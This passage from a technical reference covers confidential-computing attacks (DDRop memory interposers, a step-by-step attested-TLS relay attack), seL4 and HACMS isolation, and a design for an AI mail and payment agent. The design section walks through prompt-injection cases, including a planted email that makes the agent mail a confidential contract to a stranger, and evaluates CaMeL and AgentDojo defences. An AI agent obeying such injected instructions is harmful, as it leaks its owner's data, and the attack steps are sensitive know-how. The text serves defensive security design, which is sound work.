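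The attacker's next options depend on how the host has configured TDX. In the default mode, logical integrity, TDX doesn't detect when one VM's data has been written over another's. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, stores each block with a check value computed with the VM's own key. Data written under another VM's key fails the check, but old data still matches its old check value, so this mode doesn't provide freshness either.

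| What the attacker can do | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt another VM's memory | Yes | No |
| Switch on debugging in another VM and read its memory | Yes, with a 50% chance per attempt | No |
| Give the attacker's own VM a false measurement | Yes | Yes |

The stronger mode therefore protects the owner's running VM from this attack, but a malicious VM can still pass attestation and receive the signing key from the key server.

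DDRop can interfere with protected VMs on SEV-SNP, but De Meulemeester and colleagues claim to have forged attestation only on TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* also describes the impact on AMD as more limited, and reports that no simple software patch can fix the underlying problem.

The price of 159 dollars assumes a batch of ten and leaves out development and assembly. Development was probably the larger expense, but the team has published its designs, so later attackers won't have to repeat it. The interposer takes minutes to install and runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The attacker must also control the hypervisor and motherboard firmware,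 as in Mior, but needs physical access only once because the rest of the attack runs in software.

### Does physical access count?

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel and AMD gave the same answer to DDRop. According to *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), the two companies intend memory encryption to stop someone who removes the memory chips and reads them, but not someone who tampers with the memory connection while the server runs.

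That position makes sense for a customer who mainly fears an intruder on the provider's network. Such an intruder can take over the hypervisor but cannot insert a circuit board. De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which can open its own servers.

Much of the marketing supports the researchers' reading. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that none of the chipmakers makes the exclusion prominent. The chipmakers also recommend the technology for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a leading threat. In the same article, HD Moore, who runs the security company runZero, complains that customers find it hard to know what they are getting. Companies that build on the chips also make broad promises. Help Net Security's *Meta locks itself out of user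 data on its AI glasses* (2026) describes Private Processing, a system of confidential VMs that Meta designed so that it could not access users' data.

The exclusion is in AMD's technical documents, so an engineer can find it. But "protected from the provider" is accurate only for the provider's software and for staff who never enter the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues list three groups who could get closer:

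- technicians, administrators and contractors with access to the racks
- suppliers, or anyone who can tamper with a server or a memory module in transit
- governments and police forces that can compel access

Sakurai is concerned with a fourth and much larger group, people who own a suitable server. Without entering a data centre, they can extract the signing key from their own Intel machine, forge a report with the expected measurement, and claim that the machine belongs to a well-guarded cloud. Ordinary attestation cannot detect this, because a report identifies the processor and the software but not the building or the operator. Physical security at the data centre therefore protects the signing key only if the key server can verify that it is connected to a machine inside that data centre.

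### A genuine report on the wrong connection

The key server can also check a genuine report from the right machine and still send its secrets to an attacker. The cause is a flaw in attested TLS, a family of protocols that combine attestation with TLS, the standard encryption for web connections.

In ordinary TLS, a server presents a certificate proving its identity. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, point out that two attested versions of TLS, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, send attestation evidence in place of that certificate. The client therefore learns what the server is running but not which server it has reached. If two machines run identical software, an attacker can divert the connection from one to the other, which might be a machine the attacker can physically open.

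A second attack relays the evidence. Sardar (2026) sets out its simplest form, in which the report contains only a random number from the client:

1. The client connects to the attacker's server, believing it to be the real service, and sends a random number.
2. The attacker passes the number to a genuine confidential VM.
3. The VM returns a signed report that contains the number.
4. The attacker passes the report back. The client finds it valid and recent, and encrypts its secrets to the attacker.

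Designers can make this harder by also putting the server's public key in the report, so that the attacker needs the matching private key too. The launch procedure described earlier works this way. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven ways of linking the report to the connection during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. The tests used ProVerif, a tool that searches a model of a protocol for attacks. None of the seven guaranteed that the machine in the report was the one holding the keys that encrypt the client's data.

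The flaw was catalogued as CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026 and drew wider press attention in July. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* lists only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a multi-party confidential computing system, as affected, but Sardar and colleagues name other systems too.

| System | What its report contains | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Private Processing | Random number | No advisory in the researchers' timeline |
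| Cocos AI | Random number and public key | High-severity advisory, March 2026 |
| Contrast, from Edgeless Systems | Random number and public key | High-severity advisory, July 2026 |
| Project of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group | Random number and public key | Declared vulnerable and archived, July 2026 |

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the affected Meta system as the one for WhatsApp. The developers of Cocos AI have published an article on the limits of their design and what should replace it, *TLS and TEEs* by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina. The draft standard's authors withdrew it in July.

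Sardar and colleagues give the flaw a severity of 7.5 out of 10, above Fabricked's 5.9, and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison favours their own discovery, and the single score covers systems that are not equally easy to attack. If a report contains only a random number, anyone who can redirect the connection can relay it. If it also contains the public key, the attacker must first steal a private key from the VM, which is much harder, although *SKYFALL* suggests that a hypervisor could sometimes do it.

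Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that one way of linking attestation to a connection has failed and that the hardware's root of trust is intact. His company, Anjuna, sells an alternative, but his argument is sound. The fix Sardar and colleagues recommend needs no new hardware. The client and the VM complete the handshake, and then the VM requests a report that includes a value derived from the secret they now share. If an attacker is relaying between them, the client and the VM are on different connections with different secrets, so a relayed report contains the wrong value. The owner's key server should use this method.

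### Who joins the trusted base under each remedy

A better protocol does not help if the machine at the other end contains an interposer. Remedies for this either show who guards the machine or are meant to make tampering ineffective.

| Remedy | Who or what joins the TCB | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The provider's physical security, its TPM chips and their certificates | Tampering inside the data centre |
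| Proof of Cloud Alliance | The members who inspect machines and vote on them | Tampering after the inspection |
| TEE Anchor | The endorsing organisation, its physical security and its signing key | Tampering by its staff or suppliers |
| Check for interposers at start-up | The firmware that makes the check | Interposers that become active later |
| Counters and an integrity tree | Nobody new, as the processor's maker is already trusted | Attacks on the processor itself |
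| Protected link to the memory, as in *SecDDR* | The maker of the memory modules | Tampering inside a module |

Rezabek and colleagues' design, Data Center Execution Assurance, adds a second signature from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or software imitation of one that records which software a machine started. The cloud provider certifies its own TPMs, and the key server checks that the TPM's record and the VM's report describe the same machine. The team proved the protocol secure in a formal model that includes malicious host software, and built a prototype for TDX on Google's cloud. It does not yet work with SEV-SNP, which lacks the necessary running record of what a VM has loaded.

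The design assumes that a provider would lose more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its customers' machines. That is plausible for the company as a whole, but less so for a bribed technician or a government order that the provider has to keep secret.

TEE Anchor needs no TPM. An organisation issues a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it looks after, and the key server compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The comparison took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. An attacker who extracts a signing key from their own server can't use it to pass this check, because Intel's certificate ties the key to that server's identifier, which the organisation has not certified. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate as soon as it sells a machine or discovers an attack, without waiting for the chipmaker.

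Sakurai suggests that TEE Anchor would also reduce the danger from diverted and relayed connections. This is right for diversion, as long as every endorsed machine is safe. It works for relay only if the report contains a public key and the private key can leak only through a physical attack. A report with just a random number could come from a properly endorsed machine and still reach the client through an attacker.

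The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a public register of processors and their locations, which several organisations run jointly. According to Sakurai, adding a machine takes a majority vote and can require members to inspect it in person. This suits participants who don't trust each other, but it takes much more work. Rezabek and colleagues mention in their earlier paper that Apple combines outside certification of its hardware with sensors that detect intrusion.

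Even without these schemes, the owner has to trust the provider, because the server's physical security is part of the TCB. The schemes let the owner find out who that provider is, and so choose one in a suitable country or refuse an unknown one.

Start-up checks add little overhead and are worth having against BadRAM, but Battering RAM showed that they offer little protection against a device that behaves normally until the check has finished. DDRop also runs at full speed, so it avoids the memory slowdown that might have revealed it.

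Only new hardware would fix the cause. An integrity tree for a terabyte of memory would restore the guarantee that SGX once gave for 96 MB, but it would also bring back the slowdown that led designers to abandon such trees. *SecDDR* would avoid the tree by protecting the exchange between the processor and the memory modules, but the modules would need extra logic. In 2022 it already warned that check values alone would not stop an attacker who manipulates write commands to leave stale data in memory, which is close to what DDRop does. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes, so an owner who rents a server now has to decide whose physical security to trust.

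## An agent system built from these parts and tested against four failures

The closest precedents for this kind of agent system are two aircraft that DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) paid to redesign. One is the Unmanned Little Bird, the Boeing helicopter described earlier, and the other is a small quadcopter on which the researchers tried their methods first. Both run a large untrusted program that needs Linux beside a few small programs that must not fail. An agent and its owner's signing key could share a machine in the same way.

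### Attacks from inside an aircraft

Each aircraft has a flight computer, which steers it, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and handles the camera. seL4 runs on the mission computer and confines the camera software to a Linux virtual machine. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* explains that, on the quadcopter, one cryptographic component holds the encryption keys and is the only component that can pass commands towards the flight computer. It checks that each command came from the ground station before forwarding it. Linux can send this component messages but cannot read its memory.

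The original helicopter's mission computer ran 87,000 lines of C++ on Linux. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that a red team of professional testers broke into it within an hour, using configuration mistakes and memory bugs in third-party components. After the redesign, the red team had six weeks and all the source code and design documents, but failed to get in from outside. The organisers then gave them root access to the camera's virtual machine, to simulate a successful attack on Linux, and they still could not break out of the virtual machine.

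According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the team repeated the test in flight in February 2017, with two test pilots on board. Rogue camera software tried to change the helicopter's route, and a virus on a maintenance USB stick tried to spread to other programs. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the flight.

In August 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON convention to attack the quadcopter. None succeeded, according to the programme manager quoted in Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. A few days at a convention is a weaker test than six weeks with the source code, and the organisers had disabled the quadcopter's ability to fly. DARPA's video for the event is more informative because it shows the same break-in on two versions of the quadcopter. On the conventional version, the red team entered through an unpatched flaw in the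 camera, overwrote the encryption keys and flew the quadcopter to its own base. On the seL4 version, the break-in gave the red team control of only the camera's virtual machine, which the ground station could restart remotely.

The proofs were too limited to support DARPA's statement that the design "mathematically guaranteed" that the hackers would stay in their partition. The version of seL4 that hosts virtual machines had a proof of functional correctness but lacked the security theorems, and the proof about the start-up program covered a model of it rather than its code. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial system without such proofs. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The evidence for the design therefore combines partial proofs with unusually demanding tests.

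### Cohesix

Cohesix, an open-source project, applies seL4 to AI infrastructure. By its own account, it is a beta, version 0.9.0. It is a control plane, so it assigns jobs to machines with graphics processors and records what happens, but does not run agents or models itself. Its programs are written in Rust and run on seL4. Operators control it by reading and writing paths that look like files, and each session exposes only the paths its role allows.

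Cohesix keeps its code small by omitting many features, including a conventional file system. It also lacks encrypted web connections, so operators have to supply a private encrypted network. That network's software becomes part of the TCB for keeping their commands secret. NVIDIA's graphics software runs on a conventional host computer, as does the program that enforces leases, which are time-limited rights to use a graphics processor. Lease enforcement therefore depends on that host's entire kernel.

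Cohesix currently runs in QEMU, an emulator that runs as an ordinary program on a Mac or Linux computer. That computer's operating system can read and change everything in the emulated machine, including seL4. Cohesix's developers plan to move it to physical Arm hardware, starting with the Raspberry Pi 4. Until then, Cohesix is useful evidence about how to write a control plane for seL4, but it does not give its users a small TCB.

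### A small system for the mail-reading agent

The design below is this reference's own example, not an existing product. seL4 runs on a 64-bit Arm machine that the owner controls, and the language model runs at another company. The system has four parts:

- A Linux virtual machine contains the agent, its tools and its folder. It has no network card and no keys.
- A policy checker accepts payments of up to 200 euros to known accounts, with a limit of 1,000 euros a month.
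- A credential broker holds the signing key and takes requests only from the checker. It plays the part of the quadcopter's cryptographic component.
- A network gate holds the mail password and connects only to the mail server, the bank and the model's provider.

To make a payment, the agent writes the amount, the account and a reference into memory it shares with the checker. The checker copies the request into its own memory, so that the agent cannot change it after the check, and tests the copy against the rules. It then requests a signature from the broker and passes the signed order to the gate.

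The table gives the TCB for "the signing key never leaves the broker".

| Part | Lines of code | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | 10,000–12,000 | Heiser |
| Start-up program that creates the four parts | 2,000 | Estimate |
| Broker, including the code that loads the key | 3,000 | Estimate |
| Subtotal | 15,000–17,000 | Sum of the rows above |
| Firmware and boot loader | Tens of thousands or more | Estimate |
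| GCC, the compiler | Hundreds of thousands | Heiser |
| Processor, memory chips and IOMMU | Hardware | – |

Linux has more than 2,000 times as many lines as the subtotal. The compiler is much larger than everything else in the table, which includes it because seL4 has no machine-code proof for 64-bit Arm. An agent cannot attack the compiler from inside its virtual machine, but a compiler bug could still undermine the kernel or the broker.

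The checker, the gate, the agent and its Linux kernel are outside this TCB because none of them has access to the key. The network driver is outside it only if the IOMMU confines the network card. The TCB for the mail password is larger, since it includes the gate and its encryption library, which could add tens of thousands of lines of code. The gate and the broker are separate programs to keep that code out of the key's TCB.

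### Four failures

Suppose an injected command uses one of the root exploits from OpenAI's audit to take over the agent's Linux kernel. The red team started from this position. The attacker can read the agent's files, read and send the owner's mail, and send the checker any request. The virtual machine has no capability that gives access to the broker, so seL4 keeps the key out of reach. If the broker were an ordinary process in the agent's virtual machine, the attacker would have the key. The attacker can still request payments, but the rules limit the loss to 1,000 euros a month, paid to accounts already on the list. CHERI might have prevented the takeover if the Linux kernel had used it, but a TEE would not have.

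If the broker has a memory bug, it might accept a false length in the payment reference and copy too much of its own memory, including the key, into the reply. seL4 wouldn't prevent this, because the parser and the key share an address space and the reply uses a permitted channel. CHERI would stop the read at the end of the buffer, but the broker would crash, and payments would stop until it restarted. A TEE wouldn't help, because the bug is inside the software it protects.

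A designer without CHERI hardware can put the parser in a separate seL4 process or write the broker in a memory-safe language. The HACMS team wrote its critical components in Ivory, a memory-safe language with fixed-length arrays and no pointer arithmetic. DARPA blames faulty parsers for a significant share of successful attacks, and HACMS researchers formally verified theirs. The checker could also test each signature with the public key before releasing it. This would catch a reply full of leaked memory, but not an attacker who runs code in the broker and hides a few bits of the key in each valid signature by choosing the one-off number used to create it.

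If the owner moves the system to a rented server, neither seL4 nor CHERI stops the provider's hypervisor from reading the broker's memory. A confidential VM should prevent this, subject to the attacks described earlier. With one confidential VM, the agent's Linux would have to run as a virtual machine inside it, which takes extra hardware features and new code in seL4. With two, the owner could run Linux and the agent in one and seL4 and the small programs in the other. The processor and its closed firmware would then separate the agent from the broker, and seL4 would only separate the small programs from one another.

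Finally, suppose a stranger's email tells the agent to read contract.txt in its own folder and mail a summary to an outside address. The agent is allowed to do both, so every part of the system works as designed and the contract's contents reach the stranger.

| Failure | Does seL4 help? | Does CHERI help? | Does a TEE help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes over its guest kernel | Yes, it keeps the key out of reach | Partly, it may prevent the takeover | Only if the broker has its own confidential VM |
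| The broker's parser has a memory bug | Only if the parser and the key are in separate processes | Yes, the broker crashes instead of leaking the key | No |
| The cloud host is hostile | No | No | Yes against host software, except for known flaws; not against current physical attacks |
| An injected instruction uses permitted actions | No | No | No |

### Harm through permitted actions

The agent may read the contract, because its owner sometimes asks about it, and it may send mail, because that is its job. But the owner allows text from the contract to go only to certain people, a rule that involves both operations. When the agent sends the summary, the text is a new paragraph written by the model, and the kernel has no record of which file it came from.

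A stricter system could stop the agent from sending any mail once it has read the contract. That would block the theft, but it would also block a message to the owner's lawyer, and after a day's work the agent would probably have read something that stopped it from writing to anyone. seL4's confidentiality theorem does not help, because a policy that gives the agent both the file and the mail channel already allows the contract's contents to flow into mail.

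Designers of agent systems recognise the problem. *AgentKernel* points out that an injection inside a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an agent that is allowed to read an internal service, summarise what it finds and write a report. Each step is legitimate, but the agent leaks secrets by chaining them.

HACMS deliberately left the same gap. Cofer and colleagues assumed that every command from an authorised user is legitimate, even one that crashes the aircraft, and saw no straightforward remedy if an attacker takes over the user's identity. Prompt injection has much the same effect, because the stranger's request arrives with the agent's rights. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) similarly criticises drone communication protocols in general for being designed without regard to misuse by an adversary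 or an unskilled pilot.

### How CaMeL tracks where data came from

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps the record that the kernel lacks. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in two and a half years, and he considered this paper an exception. Schneier (2025), in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, quotes a description of CaMeL's main change, which is to treat language models as untrusted components instead of relying on them to police themselves.

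Suppose the owner writes, "Summarise notes.txt and mail the summary to Anna."

1. A planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that reads the file, summarises it and sends the result.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It tags the text of the file with its source and the people who may read it.
3. Another model, which has no tools, writes the summary. The interpreter gives the summary the tags of everything that went into it.
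4. Before the mail tool runs, a policy compares the tags with the recipient.

If S is the set of sources behind the summary, a simple policy for the mail tool is

allow(summary, recipient) if recipient ∈ readers(s) for every s in S

An instruction hidden in notes.txt cannot make the agent open the contract, because the planning model finished writing the program before any model read the notes. The hidden text can still affect the summary, so Anna might receive a false statement or a malicious link. The policy would allow this because it checks only who receives the text, and Anna is a permitted reader.

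### Benchmark results and criticism

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in the material for everyday tasks such as banking and travel. CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful injections, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). In one, a document determined whom the agent should pay, a case that CaMeL's threat model excludes. The other was arguably a false alarm, because the agent had only quoted hotel reviews that contained the text the benchmark searches for.

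*The LLMbda Calculus* also describes new runs of CaMeL. Injections succeeded when the policy checks were off. Turning the checks on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks. The paper reports near-perfect security without this loss for another system, RANDORI, so the trade-off may not be inherent in tracking data.

Two of the attacks that succeeded without policy checks came from a task that told the agent to read a file and precisely follow the instructions in it. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran, which defeated the purpose of fixing the program in advance.

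The paper argues that such defences have a limit that better engineering will not remove, because four independent systems fail on the same few cases. The payment case supports this. If the owner asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number should come from that file, and an accurate tag cannot show whether a thief has edited the file.

AgentDojo's scores also need caution, because results under attack can understate how useful a defence is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows a task in which the injection overwrote the bill that the agent had to pay, so no defence could have completed it.

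Critics also question how well CaMeL suits real agents, because the planning model has to know the format of a tool's output before it sees any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports having to add these formats to every tool description in two benchmarks, and describes this as a modest, one-time job. That is reasonable for a fixed set of office tools, but the job is harder for a coding agent, whose command shell can produce output in almost any format.

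*CaMeLoT* (2026) objects that each policy checks a single tool call, so CaMeL has no natural way to express a rule about a whole run. For example, an owner might want a guarantee that the agent eventually revokes every temporary access right it grants, which no check on a single call can establish.

### Policy code inside the trusted base

For the property "text from the contract reaches only its permitted readers", the TCB includes CaMeL's interpreter, the policies for every tool that can send data, the lists of readers and the code that assigns the tags. In the runs reported in *The LLMbda Calculus*, for example, attacks succeeded once the researchers had switched the policies off. The language models stay outside the TCB if the policies hold no matter what program the planning model writes.

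In the example system, the interpreter would have to run outside the agent's virtual machine, because an attacker who took over the Linux kernel could otherwise change the tags. It would run as another seL4 process, and the gate would accept mail only from it. The contract would also have to move to a small file service that returns tagged text. An interpreter for a restricted language might take an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 lines of code, which is nearly as much as seL4, but it would not have a proof. seL4 and CHERI will not correct a list of readers that includes the wrong person.

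Tags also become less precise when the agent uses ordinary Linux programs. If it runs a Python script on both the notes and the contract, the interpreter cannot track which input affected which part of the output, so it has to tag the whole output with both sources. The policy may then block the agent from sending even a harmless result to Anna. The owner can either approve such messages by hand, which puts the owner's judgement in the TCB, or loosen the policy.

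### Practical obstacles

The example avoids graphics processors by using a model run by another company, which can read every prompt and therefore much of the owner's mail. To run the model locally, the owner could put the graphics driver in a separate Linux virtual machine, as the LionsOS payment terminal does for its screen. Heiser warns that a driver reused in this way has a large TCB and does not belong in safety-critical devices. The driver could not reach the signing key if the IOMMU confined the graphics processor. But the virtual machine would handle every prompt, so the TCB for keeping the mail secret would include its Linux kernel and the driver.

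Linux compatibility also complicates isolating agents from each other. An owner with ten agents must either trust one Linux kernel to keep them apart or run ten virtual machines, and the static architecture of LionsOS makes it hard to add another virtual machine on request.

The 64-bit Arm version of seL4 can host virtual machines and has a proof of integrity. Heiser still listed its confidentiality proof as unfinished in March 2026, and Proofcraft dates its completion to August. All these proofs cover only one core. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran autonomous flight software in a virtual machine on seL4 and had to move two applications to a simulator because they did not fit on a single core. A coding agent that builds large programs would probably reach this limit quickly. Heiser also rules out any claim of verification for a modified kernel, so even a small change, such as adding support for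 a new board, would rule out that claim.

No single platform offers all three technologies in a form that an owner could use today.

| Platform | seL4 with its security proofs | CHERI | TEE that excludes the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable 64-bit Arm board | On one core: integrity and, since August 2026 according to Proofcraft, confidentiality | No | No |
| Morello | Not for programs that use CHERI | Yes, as an experimental board | No |
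| AMD or Intel server | No | No | Yes, with the flaws described earlier |

Arm's CCA could bring a TEE to the processor family that suits seL4 best, but seL4 would need new code and new proofs to run under a hostile hypervisor.

An owner can protect the signing key from a hostile host without a TEE by using two machines. The agent runs on a rented server, while the checker, the broker and a gate to the bank run on a small seL4 board in the owner's office. The host can still send bad requests but cannot read the key. The owner has to maintain a second machine, and payments stop whenever the board loses its connection. The mail and files on the rented server are as exposed to the host as before.
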